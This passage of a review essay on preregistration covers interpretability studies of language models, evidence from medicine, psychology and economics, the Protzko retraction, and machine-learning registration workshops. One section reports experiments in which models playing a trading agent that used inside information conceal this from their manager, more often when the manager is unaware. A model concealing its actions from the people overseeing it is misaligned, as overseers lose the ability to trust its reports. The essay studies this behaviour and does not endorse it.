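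*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) built on firmer exploratory results. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had extracted a direction for each of 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions varied mainly in valence (pleasant to unpleasant) and less strongly in arousal (calm to agitated). Hollowell had found the same pattern in one Gemma 2 model. The new study covered three sizes of Gemma 2, each before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. For most measures, the preregistration set the smallest change that would count.

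The basic pattern appeared in all six models, and the main axis correlated with human valence ratings at 0.71 to 0.78. The predictions about what would change did badly. Hollowell expected the main axis to account for more of the variation in larger models, but its share fell from 31.6% to 26.7% in the untuned models and from 31.9% to 27.3% in the tuned ones. Both drops were more than four times the floor of one percentage point. Hollowell also expected tuning to strengthen the correlations with valence and arousal ratings. On average the valence correlation rose by 0.056 and the arousal correlation fell by 0.083, and both changes were well below the floor of 0.15.

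The arousal correlation rose with model size, by 0.168 in the untuned models and 0.215 in the tuned ones. Both rises exceeded the floor, but neither passed the registered significance test (p = 0.24 and 0.20). That test was far too strict because it treated the correlations for different models as independent, although all use the same 45 rated emotions. The untuned correlation would have had to rise by about 0.25 to pass. An unregistered analysis that accounts for the shared emotions gives p-values of about 0.00001 and 0.000001.

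This looks like a real effect that a poor test missed, but it shrank in a robustness check that Hollowell had also registered. The main analysis read each model two thirds of the way through its layers, which for the smallest models means layer 17.33, rounded to 17. At layer 18, the rise in the untuned models drops from 0.168 to 0.012. Hollowell therefore calls the rise a lead rather than a finding. The registration also didn't specify how to group the comparisons or what form several of the tests would take. Hollowell settled both after extracting the data and seeing each model's own values, but before grading any of the comparisons.

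### When the instrument cannot see

A failed prediction may reflect the probe more than the network. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) based a test on a finding from neuroscience. When rats hesitate at a fork in a maze, activity in the hippocampus sometimes represents places further along one path and then the other. Sion examined whether a language model's activations, just before it chooses between two paths, contain information about the path it will reject. The model, Gemma-4-31B, read a description of a small branching map with rewards at the ends and answered A or B.

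Sion first planned to decode the final state on the rejected path. But in all 300 pilot problems, this state had the lowest reward printed in the text, so a reader could find it without following any path. Sion therefore switched to the second state on the rejected path, which was one of six candidates. Problems came in pairs that differed in the rejected branch, and the probe had to identify the state correctly in both. Guessing would achieve this 2.8% of the time.

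The probe also had to beat four baselines. One used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations. On development data the probe scored 3.0% and this baseline 15.6%, so Sion could foresee the failure, but the frozen plan allowed no more changes. On the sealed test set of 293 pairs from 200 problem families, the probe scored 2.0% and the text baseline 19.5%. The probe beat only one of the four baselines, and the verdict was "not met".

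Sion then returned to the development data to check whether the model or the probe was at fault. The probe could not identify even states on the chosen path that the prompt names explicitly. It represented each candidate by the embeddings of its label, taken out of context, and the labels were arbitrary strings. The sealed test had therefore provided very little evidence about the model. When Sion instead represented each candidate by the activations recorded as the model read its label, paired accuracy on the rejected path rose to about 69%.

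Without the earlier freeze, that figure could easily have become the paper's main result. But each problem had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each path, so a probe that recognised the chosen state could identify the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 82%. Sion had already written and hashed a plan for a second confirmatory test but cancelled it, because more data would not fix a target that a probe can predict by elimination.

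The next version gave the rejected path two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and swapped which was which between the two problems in each pair. The model read both candidate labels before the first difference in the text, so the candidates' activations were the same in both problems. A probe that used only those activations and the model's choice could not exceed 50% accuracy.

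Sion also found a mistake in the planned statistic, which counted pairs with two correct answers and assumed that guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. A probe that always changes its answer within a pair gets both right half the time, even without any information about the path. In simulations of such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion replaced it before recording any activations.

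In the positive control, the probe had to identify a state on the chosen path with 80% accuracy, but it initially reached only 39.9%. More training data and a different layer raised this to 88.6%. The probe also identified the continuation of the chosen path in 75.6% of cases, but its accuracy for the rejected path was 52.1% (p = 0.18), indistinguishable from guessing.

So the sealed test's null result was due to its instrument, but a better instrument still found nothing under the strictest conditions. This second null result is exploratory, and it is weaker evidence than the positive controls suggest. Those controls show that the probe can detect information about the path the model chose, which may be much easier to detect than a trace of the path it rejected. Sion estimated that 600 families would give only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the observed two points,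 and so didn't run another sealed test. When the text order allowed the candidates' activations to differ, accuracy on the rejected path was 70.3%, but that comparison is also exploratory.

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) investigated whether a model that solves 30 + 30 − 13 computes the unwritten 60 along the way, and found that standard probes were unreliable by testing them where the answer was known. In four language models, the activations at the last token of the prompt still contained a digit copied from the question. A probe that compared prompts differing only in that digit usually identified it correctly. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was correct only 12% to 27% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. Even when a probe succeeds, it may just be detecting the inputs.

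One of Merin's tests changes the operation from a + b to a − b and checks whether the model's activations switch from encoding the sum to encoding the difference. In a preregistered positive control, Merin applied the test just before a model writes the result, when the model must have computed it. The test failed because a probe could read even random functions of the two numbers at that point with at least 99% accuracy, so it could not do noticeably better on the sum or the difference. Merin then switched to measuring the share of variation that each value explains, set a threshold using 420 simulated datasets, and froze the new test before trying it on new controls. The new test passed on two controls. Merin had chosen one of them to replace a third, after seeing that the model solved too few of the third control's problems for it to be usable.

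In the new test on Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, the intermediate value followed the operation, with a score of 0.63 against a threshold of 0.30. The signal made up less than 1% of the remaining variation. It is also indistinguishable from the final answer with the last number added back, and Merin leaves open whether the model uses it. Earlier in the project, an initial study missed its registered threshold (0.118 against 0.15), and Merin then set a much lower one for the next study, which passed. Merin discloses this in the paper and gives the status of every analysis in an appendix.

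Merin also tested a claim by Kudo and colleagues (2026) that models work out sub-answers only while writing their reasoning. In problems that Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, Merin replaced all the activations at the five positions between the sub-answer's equation and the answer with activations from another problem. If the model were carrying a finished sub-answer through those positions, this should have changed its final answer accordingly. It did in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, whereas replacing the activations at one of the original numbers changed the answer in 88% to 90%.

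This supports Kudo and colleagues, but a reviewer of Merin's draft pointed out that the design could not detect a complete answer carried through the same positions. Another registered test with different pairs gave 8%, between the two thresholds, so the verdict was "unclear".

### Checks that blocked a conclusion

A working instrument doesn't help if the experimental manipulation fails. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports five experiments, four of them preregistered, on whether deceptive-looking answers come from a deceptive mechanism. The experiments mostly measure how much probability a model gives to each possible answer before it picks one, so they probe the network less deeply than the other studies here. Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

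| Question | Preregistered? | Result | Failed checks and corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Does telling a model to choose a number secretly create a hidden choice? | Yes | No; later answers were spread over all ten options | One analysis had matched the wrong records, and Shkolnikov withdrew the reading based on it |
| 2. Does a false answer show that the model preferred it? | Yes | No; random sampling sometimes picked the answer the model ranked lower | None |
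| 3. Does a model conceal more when the recipient is unaware, or when concealment pays? | Yes | Yes for the recipient's knowledge; unresolved for the payoff | The checks on the payoff failed |
| 4. Does a goal alone produce as much concealment as an explicit tactic? | No | No; the tactic added 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen | Shkolnikov settled the analysis rules after data collection had begun |
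| 5. Does the recipient's belief explain the effect in experiment 3? | Yes | Inconclusive | The first run failed its checks; in the second, one of three conditions did not work |

The first experiment's prediction was unlikely to fail, because every run had exactly the same transcript up to the word "DONE". The model was therefore in the same state each time and could not have been holding a different number in each run. The comparison with a choice stated in the prompt is more useful, since the models later reported that choice with about 99.9% probability. This contrast supports Shkolnikov's objection to an earlier study that had interpreted changing answers as drifting beliefs. The withdrawn interpretation concerned prompts that order the model to reveal its choice. After Shkolnikov matched the records properly, such orders mattered mainly when there was no choice to reveal.

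In the third experiment, the model played a trading system that had acted on inside information, and its manager asked whether it had known beforehand. When the manager did not already know, the model's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The effect was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the question was phrased positively, but 8 points and 1 point when it was phrased negatively. These figures come from runs in which concealment had no financial consequence, whereas the registered main comparison covers all payoffs.

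The plan also included questions to check that the models understood which kind of report would cost money. In the conditions that mattered most, the models did not answer these reliably enough. Under the original rule, a failed check meant leaving the payoff comparison out of the results. Shkolnikov changed this during the study and now reports the numbers without drawing a conclusion from them. Telling the model to maximise profit made it conceal more even when concealment lost money. Given the failed checks, the model may have misunderstood the payoffs and concealed more while trying to maximise profit, so the result does not establish that the instruction worked in some way unrelated to profit.

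The experiment that was not preregistered bears on the paper's most ambitious question, where a deceptive strategy comes from. It also had to be corrected, because when the models could reason before answering, about 87% of the reasoning texts stated the answer before Shkolnikov measured the preference. After Shkolnikov cut the texts off before they stated the answer, the gap between goal and tactic was 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. The gap is large, and a preregistered repeat would be a simple next step.

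### How the studies compare

| Study | Who ran it | Registered predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Richards | Independent researcher | None of three met: two falsified, one undefined |
| Sion | École de technologie supérieure, Montréal | The main prediction failed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hubei University, Wuhan | The original failed; the replacement held at both layers |
| Hollowell | University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill | None of the four described above met |
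| Shkolnikov | Independent researcher | Of four experiments, two clear results, one partial and one inconclusive |
| Merin | Independent researcher | Mostly rules for sorting results, so a success rate has little meaning |

A combined success rate would be misleading because some predictions were much more likely to fail than others. The outcome of Shkolnikov's first experiment was almost certain in advance, whereas Richards's prediction required an increase of at least 25% in a quantity that nobody had measured in this setting. The undefined and inconclusive verdicts also shouldn't be counted as failures, since they neither support nor weaken the claim.

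Five of the six papers have a single author, and none comes from a company that builds the leading models. The budgets were small. Sion spent about $4 on computing, and Zhang and colleagues used one graphics card for less than two hours. AI tools did some of the work that a larger team would share. Richards used assistants from three companies for coding and adversarial review, and Shkolnikov wrote the data-collection and analysis code with AI help. Experiments this small are also easy to run privately before registering a plan, and most of the plans are in repositories that the authors control.

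None of the six papers reports that another team has repeated its registered test, which is unsurprising for work this recent. Hollowell's finding that the emotion pattern from Claude reappears in all six Gemma models comes closest to an independent replication. It is probably the best-supported positive result in the six papers, though the registered predictions were about something else. The two projects also share a method and similar material, since Claude wrote the stories that Hollowell used to extract the emotions.

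These studies are a poor guide to how often claims about network internals are wrong. Researchers who choose to preregister are probably more careful than average, and they pick questions that a single frozen calculation can settle. Readers also see only a selection of the results. Suppose 20 teams register a prediction and half of them succeed. Teams whose predictions failed have good reason to advertise the preregistration, as Richards does in the title, because it shows that they did not steer the analysis. If a search finds nine of the ten failures but only five of the ten successes, the success rate appears to be 36%. If instead seven of the teams with failed predictions publish nothing and the search finds everyone else, it appears to be 77%. Without a public list of every plan registered for this kind of work, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

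## Is there evidence that preregistration makes findings more reliable?

Medicine, psychology and economics have used preregistration for long enough that researchers can compare registered studies with unregistered ones. Almost all the comparisons are observational, because either authors chose whether to register or a registration rule took effect while other things were changing too. Most also measure reliability indirectly, by counting how often studies support their hypotheses. A lower share of positive results can mean fewer false positives, but it can also mean that researchers tested less plausible ideas.

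### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. Investigators had registered all 25 later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

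The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the secondary outcomes. In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If they had been free to present that measure as the main result, they could have reported success in about half of the later trials, which is close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not name a primary outcome.

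But in this sample, all the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin found that investigators used placebos about as often in both periods (60% and 64% of trials), so tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation. They could not rule out improvements in ordinary medical care, which leave a new treatment less room to help. NHLBI also became much more involved in designing the trials. They say their study cannot establish cause.

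Their tables show two further complications. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the registry opened, so most of these registrations probably came after the trial was under way. The later trials were also less likely to measure something like blood pressure or artery width, which is usually easier to improve than survival (about 4 of 25 did, compared with roughly 16 of the 30 earlier trials). This shift does not explain most of the decline, because the success rate among trials that measured deaths or illness still fell from about 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

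Deaths from any cause provide a partial check, because investigators cannot redefine that outcome after seeing the data. If the later trials differed only in that investigators could no longer pick their outcomes, the results for deaths should have been similar in both groups. Five of the 30 earlier trials showed a significant reduction in deaths, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.29), so the check is inconclusive.

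### Registered reports in psychology

The largest difference comes from registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports with the first in 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

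The 96% is hard to explain without some form of bias. If a share π of the hypotheses is true, the expected share of positive results is

π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05,

where power is the chance of detecting a true effect. With 90% power, a figure of 44% implies that about 46% of the hypotheses are true. No value of π gives 96%, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 90% of the studies would succeed. Many psychology studies have much lower power than that. Selective publication, p-hacking or HARKing must therefore have distorted the ordinary literature.

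It is less clear how much of the gap would close if everyone used registered reports. Suppose the hypotheses in ordinary papers were as plausible as those in registered reports, and tests of them also gave positive results 44% of the time. For 96% of the published results to be positive, between 93% and 97% of the negative results would have to turn positive or go unpublished. In antidepressant research, by comparison, 48% of negative trials were published, according to a figure cited in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*.

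Part of the gap probably arises because registered reports test riskier hypotheses. A journal's promise to publish a null result is most useful to researchers who doubt an effect or want to repeat a contested experiment. Researchers who expect a striking success have less reason to accept an extra round of review.

Matching papers by topic can reduce this problem. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, compared registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers and still found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They judged the registered reports more rigorous and no less novel. Half of the pairs shared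 a lead author or a journal, which makes differences between research teams a less likely explanation. But the ratings are other researchers' judgments of the studies and don't measure whether the findings were true.

If psychic powers do not exist, parapsychology avoids the problem of riskier hypotheses, because every positive result in the field is false, however plausible its author thought the hypothesis. Wiseman and colleagues compared registered and unregistered reports from 17 years of the *European Journal of Parapsychology* and concluded that registration had probably reduced questionable practices. They call this evidence circumstantial, since more careful researchers may have been more likely to register.

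### Ordinary preregistration in psychology

Most preregistered studies are not registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before the results are known. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports to isolate the effect of the plan itself. It matched each of 193 preregistered studies that had won a prize or badge for preregistering with an unregistered study from the same year that cited similar literature. It also summarises two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, that mixed registered reports with other preregistered studies.

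| Comparison | Form of preregistration | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, other papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration | 69% | 68% |

The four teams counted different things, so the table is weaker evidence than it seems that the journal's commitment has an effect and the plan has none. Scheel and colleagues counted one hypothesis per paper. For preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted the first result that matched each registered hypothesis, but for the others they counted every result not labelled as a check or as exploratory. These include many minor results, which may have lowered the figure for ordinary papers and hidden a real difference. The estimate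 is also imprecise. If the rate for ordinary papers is 68%, the 99% interval is consistent with a rate of 55% to 79% for preregistered studies.

Preregistered studies could be more reliable than other studies even if both reported the same share of positive results. Suppose two groups each test 200 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The first group uses small samples and flexible analyses, and gets 50 true positives and 30 false ones. The second preregisters and uses larger samples, and gets 75 true positives and 5 false ones. Both groups report 80 positive results, but the first group's are six times as likely to be false.

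Preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants against 116) and included a power calculation more than twice as often (55% against 23%). Van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size and still found no difference in the proportion of positive results, though they call this a crude test. Effect sizes were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but chance could explain that (p = .175).

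The larger samples are an advantage whatever caused them. Writing a plan may have prompted researchers to work out how many participants they needed. But researchers who preregister may be more conscientious, or have more money for participants, and might have run larger studies anyway.

### Registration with and without an analysis plan

In economics, researchers can register a trial without committing to an analysis, because the American Economic Association's registry makes the analysis plan optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this to examine the effects of each separately. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Of these papers, 83 had a trial that was registered before it ended, and 44 of those registrations included an analysis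 plan.

P-hacking tends to leave too many results just past the significance threshold and too few just short of it. Brodeur and colleagues therefore calculated what share of the results close to the 5% threshold were significant. Registration alone made almost no difference to this share (2 percentage points, p = 0.45). Among registered trials, the share was about 10 points lower for those with an analysis plan. Using a second method, they estimated that significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones for trials with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely for registered trials without one.

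This fits the idea that a registration works only if it is specific enough to rule something out. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Brodeur and colleagues added the comparison after writing their own plan, and they call it exploratory. The 10-point difference does not appear at the 10% threshold. According to a footnote, trials with a plan were also no less likely than *unregistered* trials to land just past the 5% threshold. So the difference may be partly because registered trials without a plan landed there unusually often.

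Differences between authors and journals could also contribute. Results in the top five journals were about 25 percentage points more likely to come from a registered trial. There was also fairly little bias to remove. Across all the trials, a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as a nonsignificant one. The figure was 4.72 in earlier work on instrumental variables, a method economists use to infer causes without an experiment.

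Self-selection is less of a problem when registration is compulsory, because careless researchers have to register too. Brodeur and colleagues cite two studies of such rules in medicine. Fang and Humphreys (2015), in unpublished work, found no change in p-values near the 0.05 threshold after medical journals began to require registration. Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements for drug trials reduced bias in favour of the sponsor. The two results are compatible, since a sponsor can distort the evidence without pushing individual p-values just under 0.05.

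### Plans that authors do not follow

All these comparisons treat a paper as preregistered whether or not it followed its plan. In the registered economics papers, about a third of the estimates were for outcomes not mentioned in the registration. Eight of the 83 papers contained no estimates for a registered outcome. Economics, unlike psychology, has no established norm of disclosing such departures.

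Franco and colleagues (2016) compared published papers with the records of a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. They found that about 40% of the studies left out at least one experimental condition and about 70% left out at least one outcome measure, according to Brodeur and colleagues. Cummins and colleagues cite 11 studies from various fields that found that departures from registered plans were common. Three of these also found that authors often did not disclose the departures. There is no single reliable rate of departure, partly because many plans are too vague to tell whether authors followed them.

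Preregistration looks less effective than it could be when authors don't follow their plans. Suppose following a plan lowers the share of positive results from 80% to 50%, but only a third of authors follow theirs. The average for preregistered papers will be 70%, so a comparison with other papers will show a drop of 10 percentage points instead of 30. The 10-point drop is still the relevant figure for a reader who sees the word "preregistered" and does not check the plan.

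### The Protzko retraction

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published what looked like much more direct evidence in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Over six years, four laboratories chose 16 new effects from pilot studies, tested each one again with a large sample, and then tried to replicate one another's findings. They reported that 86% replicated, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier projects, according to a news report quoted in *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. On average, the effects in the replications were 97% as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test. The team credited preregistration, large samples and openness about methods.

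The paper's co-authors included Brian Nosek, head of the Center for Open Science, which runs the Open Science Framework. The centre promoted the paper in a post titled *the reforms are working*.

The design could not support that conclusion. Every laboratory was supposed to use the same rigorous practices, so there was no comparison group. The laboratories also chose their effects after pilot testing, knowing that others would try to replicate them. This gave them a good reason to pick effects that were easy to reproduce, and that choice alone could explain the high success rate.

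In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer pointed out that the original researchers had not preregistered their analyses of replicability, although they claimed in their own paper that they had. The project had originally set out to study a different subject, the "decline effect", which is the idea that effects shrink as scientists keep investigating them.

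The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after investigating it for more than seven months. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes the retraction notice, which lists a misstatement of the hypotheses, missing preregistration, incomplete reporting, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The paper stated that the laboratories had to preregister all their pilot studies too, but Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, found only a handful of those registrations.

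"We are embarrassed by our elementary errors," the retracted paper's authors replied, as quoted by Hill (2024) in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*. Hullman objects that they attribute the retraction to wrongly saying they had preregistered a few analyses, when the problems went much further. Reviewers had asked for more information about the pilot studies before publication. The two sides also disagree about what the journal offered next. A commentary hosted by UNSW, an Australian university, says the journal invited the authors to revise and resubmit, while one of the critics says the editors only left open the possibility of a new paper.

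The retraction removes one piece of evidence for preregistration but provides none against it. Peer review did not keep the false statement about preregistration out of print, but critics could prove it false because the project's plans and drafts were public. Without those records, the change of subject would have been much harder to detect.

A better study would try to replicate a sample of preregistered findings and a matched sample of findings that were not preregistered, and it would have to be large. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated tests of 274 published claims and found a significant result in the original direction for 55%. A team would need about 160 findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the replication rate from 55% to 70%. That is about 320 replications, more than in that entire project, and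 self-selection would still complicate the comparison.

### Evidence from machine learning

Hofman and colleagues designed a preregistration template for machine learning and watched six PhD students use it. Before training a model, the students filled in the first part with their question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the data and the measure of success. Before opening the test set, they filled in the second part, describing the finished model and any changes to the first part. The task was to predict depression in teenagers from a US survey, with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Each student had one 90-minute session, including an introduction and a closing interview. The researchers had shuffled the outcomes in the data they gave students beforehand, so that students could not find strong predictors before committing to a plan.

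The exercise influenced some of the students' choices. Several had to be reminded to commit to an approach before training, and Hofman and colleagues think they would otherwise have tried more than one and kept whichever did better. One student planned to replace missing values with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the plan. Keeping to the plan makes the result easier to interpret, though the model may be slightly worse.

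Five of the six students saw benefits in the template. However, when asked what they would do if the test score was disappointing, three described going back to the test data, for example by changing the settings and testing again. Two of these three also thought they should be able to keep updating their registration. The study cannot show whether the template makes published results more accurate, because it had no control group and researchers were on hand to issue reminders. But the results suggest that people will not learn from a form alone why they should use a test set only once.

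Two experiments come closer to measuring reliability because they used tasks with known answers. Thomas and colleagues tested waiting for the next language model, and Liu tested a written rule for claiming success. Both experiments support the idea that committing in advance can prevent false positives, though Liu's agents also missed more real signals. Neither tested preregistration by human researchers.

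Researchers could also use AI agents to run the randomised experiment that other fields lack. They could randomly assign agents either to register a plan or to explore freely, give them datasets with known answers, and count both false claims and missed effects. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 per run for their agents, and at that price 1,000 runs would cost less than $2,000. Applying the results to people would require caution, because the experiment would test only AI agents.

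## What are the objections, and why is the practice still uncommon in machine learning?

In psychology, the largest difference in results came from registered reports, which reviewers accept before the experiments begin. Machine learning researchers have tried this format at three small workshops attached to large conferences.

### The workshops of 2019 to 2021

The first was a trial at the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). In *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019) invited papers that contained a plan but no experiments. Researchers whose plans were accepted then had 11 weeks to carry them out. The organisers hoped that reviewers would stop favouring small gains on benchmarks, and that publishing failed ideas would keep other groups from trying them again. ICCV's official list, *Should We Pre-Register Experiments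 in Computer Vision?* (2019), has five papers, while the bibliography VisionBib has seven.

In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) ran a larger pilot at the NeurIPS conference. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, came out in July 2021 with 23 completed papers. At least one accepted proposal, *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (2020), is missing. It was one of eight contributed talks and, according to its page, its results were due to appear in the proceedings, but only the other seven are there. Seven out of eight is still a good completion rate, although the organisers may have picked the most promising proposals for talks.

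According to the organisers' site, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals. At least 24 had been accepted the year before. Authors had about six and a half months to produce results, and second-round reviewers were to check that the authors had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments. One of the ten proposals became Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence's *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2022), whose published abstract still calls the work a "proposal".

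The workshop opened with a summary of positive and negative results from earlier years, but the abstract of *Opening remarks* (NeurIPS, 2021) does not give the number of each. Those numbers would have allowed a comparison with psychology, where 56% of registered reports did not support their first hypothesis.

In *The pre-registration workshop*, the organisers Albanie, Henriques and colleagues cited requests to repeat the event as a sign of strong interest. The effect on the wider field was small. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) wrote in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* that the workshops had apparently led to neither publications nor a change in practice. They were wrong about publications, since the 2020 papers had been out for two years, but they seem to have been right that practice had not changed. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for compulsory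 preregistration, notes that AI venues still did not require it.

Some venues at the edges of the field are exceptions. The Mining Software Repositories conference piloted a registered reports track in 2020, and a journal on recommender systems allows preregistration, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023).

### Conference deadlines and incentives

In a 2021 column, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen reviewed the submission rules of the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports. He also considered and rejected several reasons why AI might not need them. For example, he rejected the argument that AI research is mostly theoretical because he and a colleague had found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental.

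Gundersen considered the conference calendar a more serious obstacle. Most top AI conferences have one deadline a year and one round of review, but a registered report needs two rounds, with the experiments in between. If authors miss the second deadline, the conference is left with a description of an experiment and no result. Gundersen concluded that the format probably belongs in journals, and ended by asking where anyone could submit the first registered report in AI. *Nature* opened the format to all its disciplines in June 2026, so it is now an option, though not a realistic one for most papers.

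Ordinary preregistration needs no reviewers, so review schedules do not explain why so few researchers use it. Incentives probably matter more. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that researchers may quickly abandon a method that fails to beat the best existing score, because they are unlikely to get it published. Registering a prediction makes such a failure visible, and most of the benefit goes to readers rather than the author.

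### Is there anything to register?

Søgaard and colleagues present the arguments as a dialogue about language-processing research between Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart first objects that many projects have no hypothesis. He mentions a 2019 study of a multilingual language model, which found that knowledge learned in one language transferred to others, and transferred best when the languages had similar grammar. The researchers could hardly have known in advance which differences between languages would matter. Zeny answers that such work is exploratory and researchers would not have to register it.

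In *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024), Herrmann, Lange and colleagues agree that most of the field's experiments are exploratory but object that researchers present them as confirmatory. A typical paper introduces a method and shows that it beats older ones. Its authors know their own method best and often choose the datasets, so the comparison tends to favour the new method. Herrmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study of methods for predicting survival times, in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on the analyst's choice of datasets, metrics and ways of combining results.

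The objection is therefore a good argument against requiring every paper to have a plan, but not against preregistration itself. Vaccaro addresses a similar worry, that chance discoveries would be lost, by saying that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. She adds that a plan can commit researchers to an estimate or a forecast as easily as to a significance test.

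If papers are labelled confirmatory or exploratory and reviewers trust the confirmatory ones more, supervisors may steer students away from open-ended work, as Socart fears. Herrmann and colleagues describe a related problem: reviewers often want purely experimental papers to include a better application or a theoretical justification. Labelling work honestly will remain unattractive until venues accept good exploratory papers as such.

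The boundary between exploratory and confirmatory analysis can also be hard to enforce. A researcher who finds something unexpected may search the literature for an earlier paper that predicted it and present that prediction as the hypothesis. The hypothesis is older than the data, but the researcher chose it because of the data. This is a variant of HARKing, and a dated plan exposes it in the same way.

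Some researchers want to record their work but think registration is the wrong way to do it. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a psychologist who builds computer models of reasoning says she cannot specify an analysis in advance because she develops the model as she works. Recording every decision on a registry would take dozens of entries per project. She prefers a public notebook with a version history, which lets others see where she made a choice and build the alternatives she did not choose.

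A notebook suits the exploratory stage well, but it does not control the false-positive rate. The essay accepts that a test meant to control this rate needs a very specific plan, and that any departure from that plan makes the p-value incorrect. A project could therefore use a notebook until the freeze and a plan after it.

### Speed and priority

Whether registration slows research depends on its form. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers approve every plan, so Socart can object that the extra round of review takes reviewers' time and delays experiments that would otherwise take days. At the 2021 workshop, authors waited 33 days between the proposal deadline and the decision. That is long for an experiment that takes an afternoon, but short compared with months of training on expensive hardware. Bell and Kampman similarly argue that early feedback should become more attractive as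 computing costs rise.

Ordinary preregistration involves no such wait, but it still takes effort. In a 2022 survey cited in *Reproducibility*, researchers reported that preregistration could make projects longer and more stressful, but they recommended it overall.

Public plans also raise a question of priority. In one of Socart's examples, Ann and Bob have the same idea and Bob registers it first. Ann gives up and Bob never finishes, so nobody runs the experiment. If Ann were allowed to use Bob's plan, he would have a reason not to publish it, because a larger laboratory could finish before him. Zeny suggests letting both register the same study, but reviewers would then have to treat work up to two years old as simultaneous. Socart doubts that they would, since many already ignore a three-month rule.

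*On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (Massacci, 2026) proposes making shared plans the norm at software engineering conferences. Reviewers would assess a proposal one year, and anyone could submit a short report of results the next. It would then do less harm if the original authors dropped out, and several groups might replicate the same test. But AI changes quickly, so a plan that names particular language models might be out of date before anyone reports a result.

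### Registering after the result

No record proves that a researcher had not run the experiment before registering the plan. Vaccaro replies that a dishonest researcher can always lie, but that a public plan makes the lie riskier and easier to detect, especially if the researcher also shares the raw outputs and code.

Zeny answers that researchers should register before collecting the data. Socart objects that this would allow only one preregistered study per dataset, and that few language-processing papers introduce a new dataset. Zeny welcomes this limit because the field already relies too heavily on the same benchmarks. Socart is right that the rule would exclude most current papers, but it would allow more than one study per dataset. Several teams can register tests of the same data if they all do so before anyone opens it.

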